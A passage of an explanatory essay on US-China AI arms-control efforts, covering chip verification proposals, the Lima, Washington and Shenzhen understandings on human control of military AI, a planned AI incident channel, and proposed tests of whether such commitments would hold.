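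Inspectors might need to check only a small sample of a country's chips. If a forbidden training run used 1,000 of the country's 100,000 declared chips, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. But if the run used undeclared chips, the chance would be zero, so inspectors would also need a reliable register of chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that reveals tampering. The processor could check that the chip's work follows agreed rules. Two governments could examine the design together and update the rules later.

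These are mostly proposals. Nobody has publicly shown that such a device can resist tampering by the engineers of a state that owns it and has time to take it apart. The many chips already in use would need other methods. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. Many officials would see a verification device as a backdoor. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China, though the company denied there were any.

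Records also wouldn't help verify a promise that humans will make military decisions, because a record can prove that an officer pressed a button but can't show whether the officer thought about it first.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese record on AI is short, and some of it rests on what one official said afterwards.

| Date | What the governments published | What participants or officials described |
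|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | No agreement | An argument over risks and export controls |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| September 2026, Washington | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Chinese aims for the next round |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | In China's account, AI should stay under human control | In Bessent's account, no major military operation without a human |
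| 27 November 2026 | No known result | A date for the next dialogue |

The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In 1946, the Soviet Union had reacted in much the same way to American plans for controlling atomic energy.

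Six months later, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement would still let either country use AI to interpret radar warnings or recommend targets, as long as a person gave the final order. Some accounts, including one in the Los Angeles Times, overstated it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. The promise probably didn't constrain either country much, since few leaders want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

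After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The two governments also adopted the phrase "strategic stability" for their relationship. Liu (2026), a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and concluded that they meant different things by it. She wrote that Washington was advertising deals, while Beijing was advertising a doctrine. Cold War negotiators struggled for years over the same phrase, so it is not encouraging that the two governments adopted it so easily.

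The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in the United States in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After that month's summit, each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another exchange in November, though the White House wrote "by November" and used "super intelligence" where the Chinese account used "AI".

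Neither government defined an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. 李 and 赫德林 point out in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* that no American federal law explicitly requires this. Washington could therefore have a working line to Beijing but not report an incident, because an American laboratory had not told the government about it.

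Some Chinese participants seem to want firmer rules. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators described their aims to 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, which reported them in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one. This is the closest the two countries have come to Schelling's kind of shared doctrine, though it is a second-hand account of one side's hopes.

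### The Shenzhen understanding

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. This comes from the official Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from the Xinhua news agency. The account does not mention military operations. Xi had also used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows, so his repeating it in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new commitment.

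The military part comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it. Bessent gave two versions in the same sentence, first that humans would always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second.

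Even the second version leaves a lot open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference seven weeks after Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The two announcements are compatible if one person's approval can cover thousands of drones. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

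The understanding has some value. As far as is known, China's government has not publicly contradicted Bessent, and a norm can begin as a loose phrase that officials later make precise. But an unwritten promise is easy to reinterpret, and Beijing has not published this one.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told his interviewer that the military understanding would not affect the competition and that the United States had curtailed remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rules. The timing of the rules probably strengthened the suspicion that had spoiled the Geneva talks. The presidents met anyway, which suggests that both governments now keep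 talks on AI risk separate from the dispute over chips, at least while neither has to concede much in them.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed November 27 for their promised exchange. By the start of December, there seems to have been no public account of its results or confirmation that it took place. The officials may have met quietly and delayed an announcement until the December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

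### Channels that close

A line of communication can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military contacts with the United States to punish it for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The suspension came when a misread exercise or a collision would have been most dangerous. The two countries agreed to restore the contacts only in November 2023, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that communication remained limited in practice.

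The Pentagon and the Chinese military are trying again. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and a new working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The AI dialogue is weak in a different way, because it is part of the trade talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily end too.

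### Use and research

None of these agreements limits research. A laboratory in either country can use AI to look for submarines, design warheads or break into networks without its government breaking any promise it made in Lima, Washington or Shenzhen. The agreements concern who gives an order once a weapon exists, so they might prevent an accident in a crisis but do very little about a race to build the weapon.

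The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, but not laboratory research. American negotiators explained that the ban began with field tests, the stage at which the other side's satellites and ships could observe the work. Much military AI research never reaches a stage that outsiders can observe so easily.

Talks among larger groups of countries have also focused on the use of military AI. At a 2023 summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed text, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. The change of government in Washington explains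 part of this, but the United States and China, which have the most military AI to restrain, have both stopped endorsing the texts as they have become more specific.

Separate United Nations talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. They work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold further consultations on these weapons. A large majority can put pressure on governments but can't create a doctrine between rivals that stay out.

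### A test under pressure

The most useful evidence on the ABM Treaty would be the Soviet leadership's records from between Glassboro and the start of formal talks in November 1969. If officials were already arguing that Soviet defences would provoke more American missiles before Safeguard survived its vote in August 1969, American ideas had probably persuaded some of them. If the argument first appears after the vote, alongside warnings about American radars, Moscow was more likely using it as a respectable justification for something it already wanted.

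With AI, evidence that shared doctrine holds has to come from a case where a government keeps a promise to its own disadvantage. Suppose a Chinese software agent got into an American port's computers during a confrontation over Taiwan. Beijing would have to admit the failure mid-crisis, and Washington would have to believe it. If Chinese officials used the channel within hours and the Americans held back while they checked, both sides would have acted on the shared ideas even though doing so was risky. Weaker evidence would come sooner, such as a published definition of an incident, or Beijing restating Bessent's rule about military operations in its own words.

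Armed forces could test the rule about human decisions in their own exercises. One group of commanders would face an opponent whose machines act in seconds, and another would face a slower opponent. If officers in the first group began approving recommendations without reading them, the rule would be failing under the pressure it was meant to withstand. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime. Liao wants governments to work through such scenarios now, "before paying a terrible price".

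Engineers could test the hardware proposals in a similar way. American and Chinese teams would each receive the same verification chips, a large budget and a year to forge the chips' records without leaving evidence of tampering. If both teams failed, governments would have some reason to consider limits on training as well as on use.
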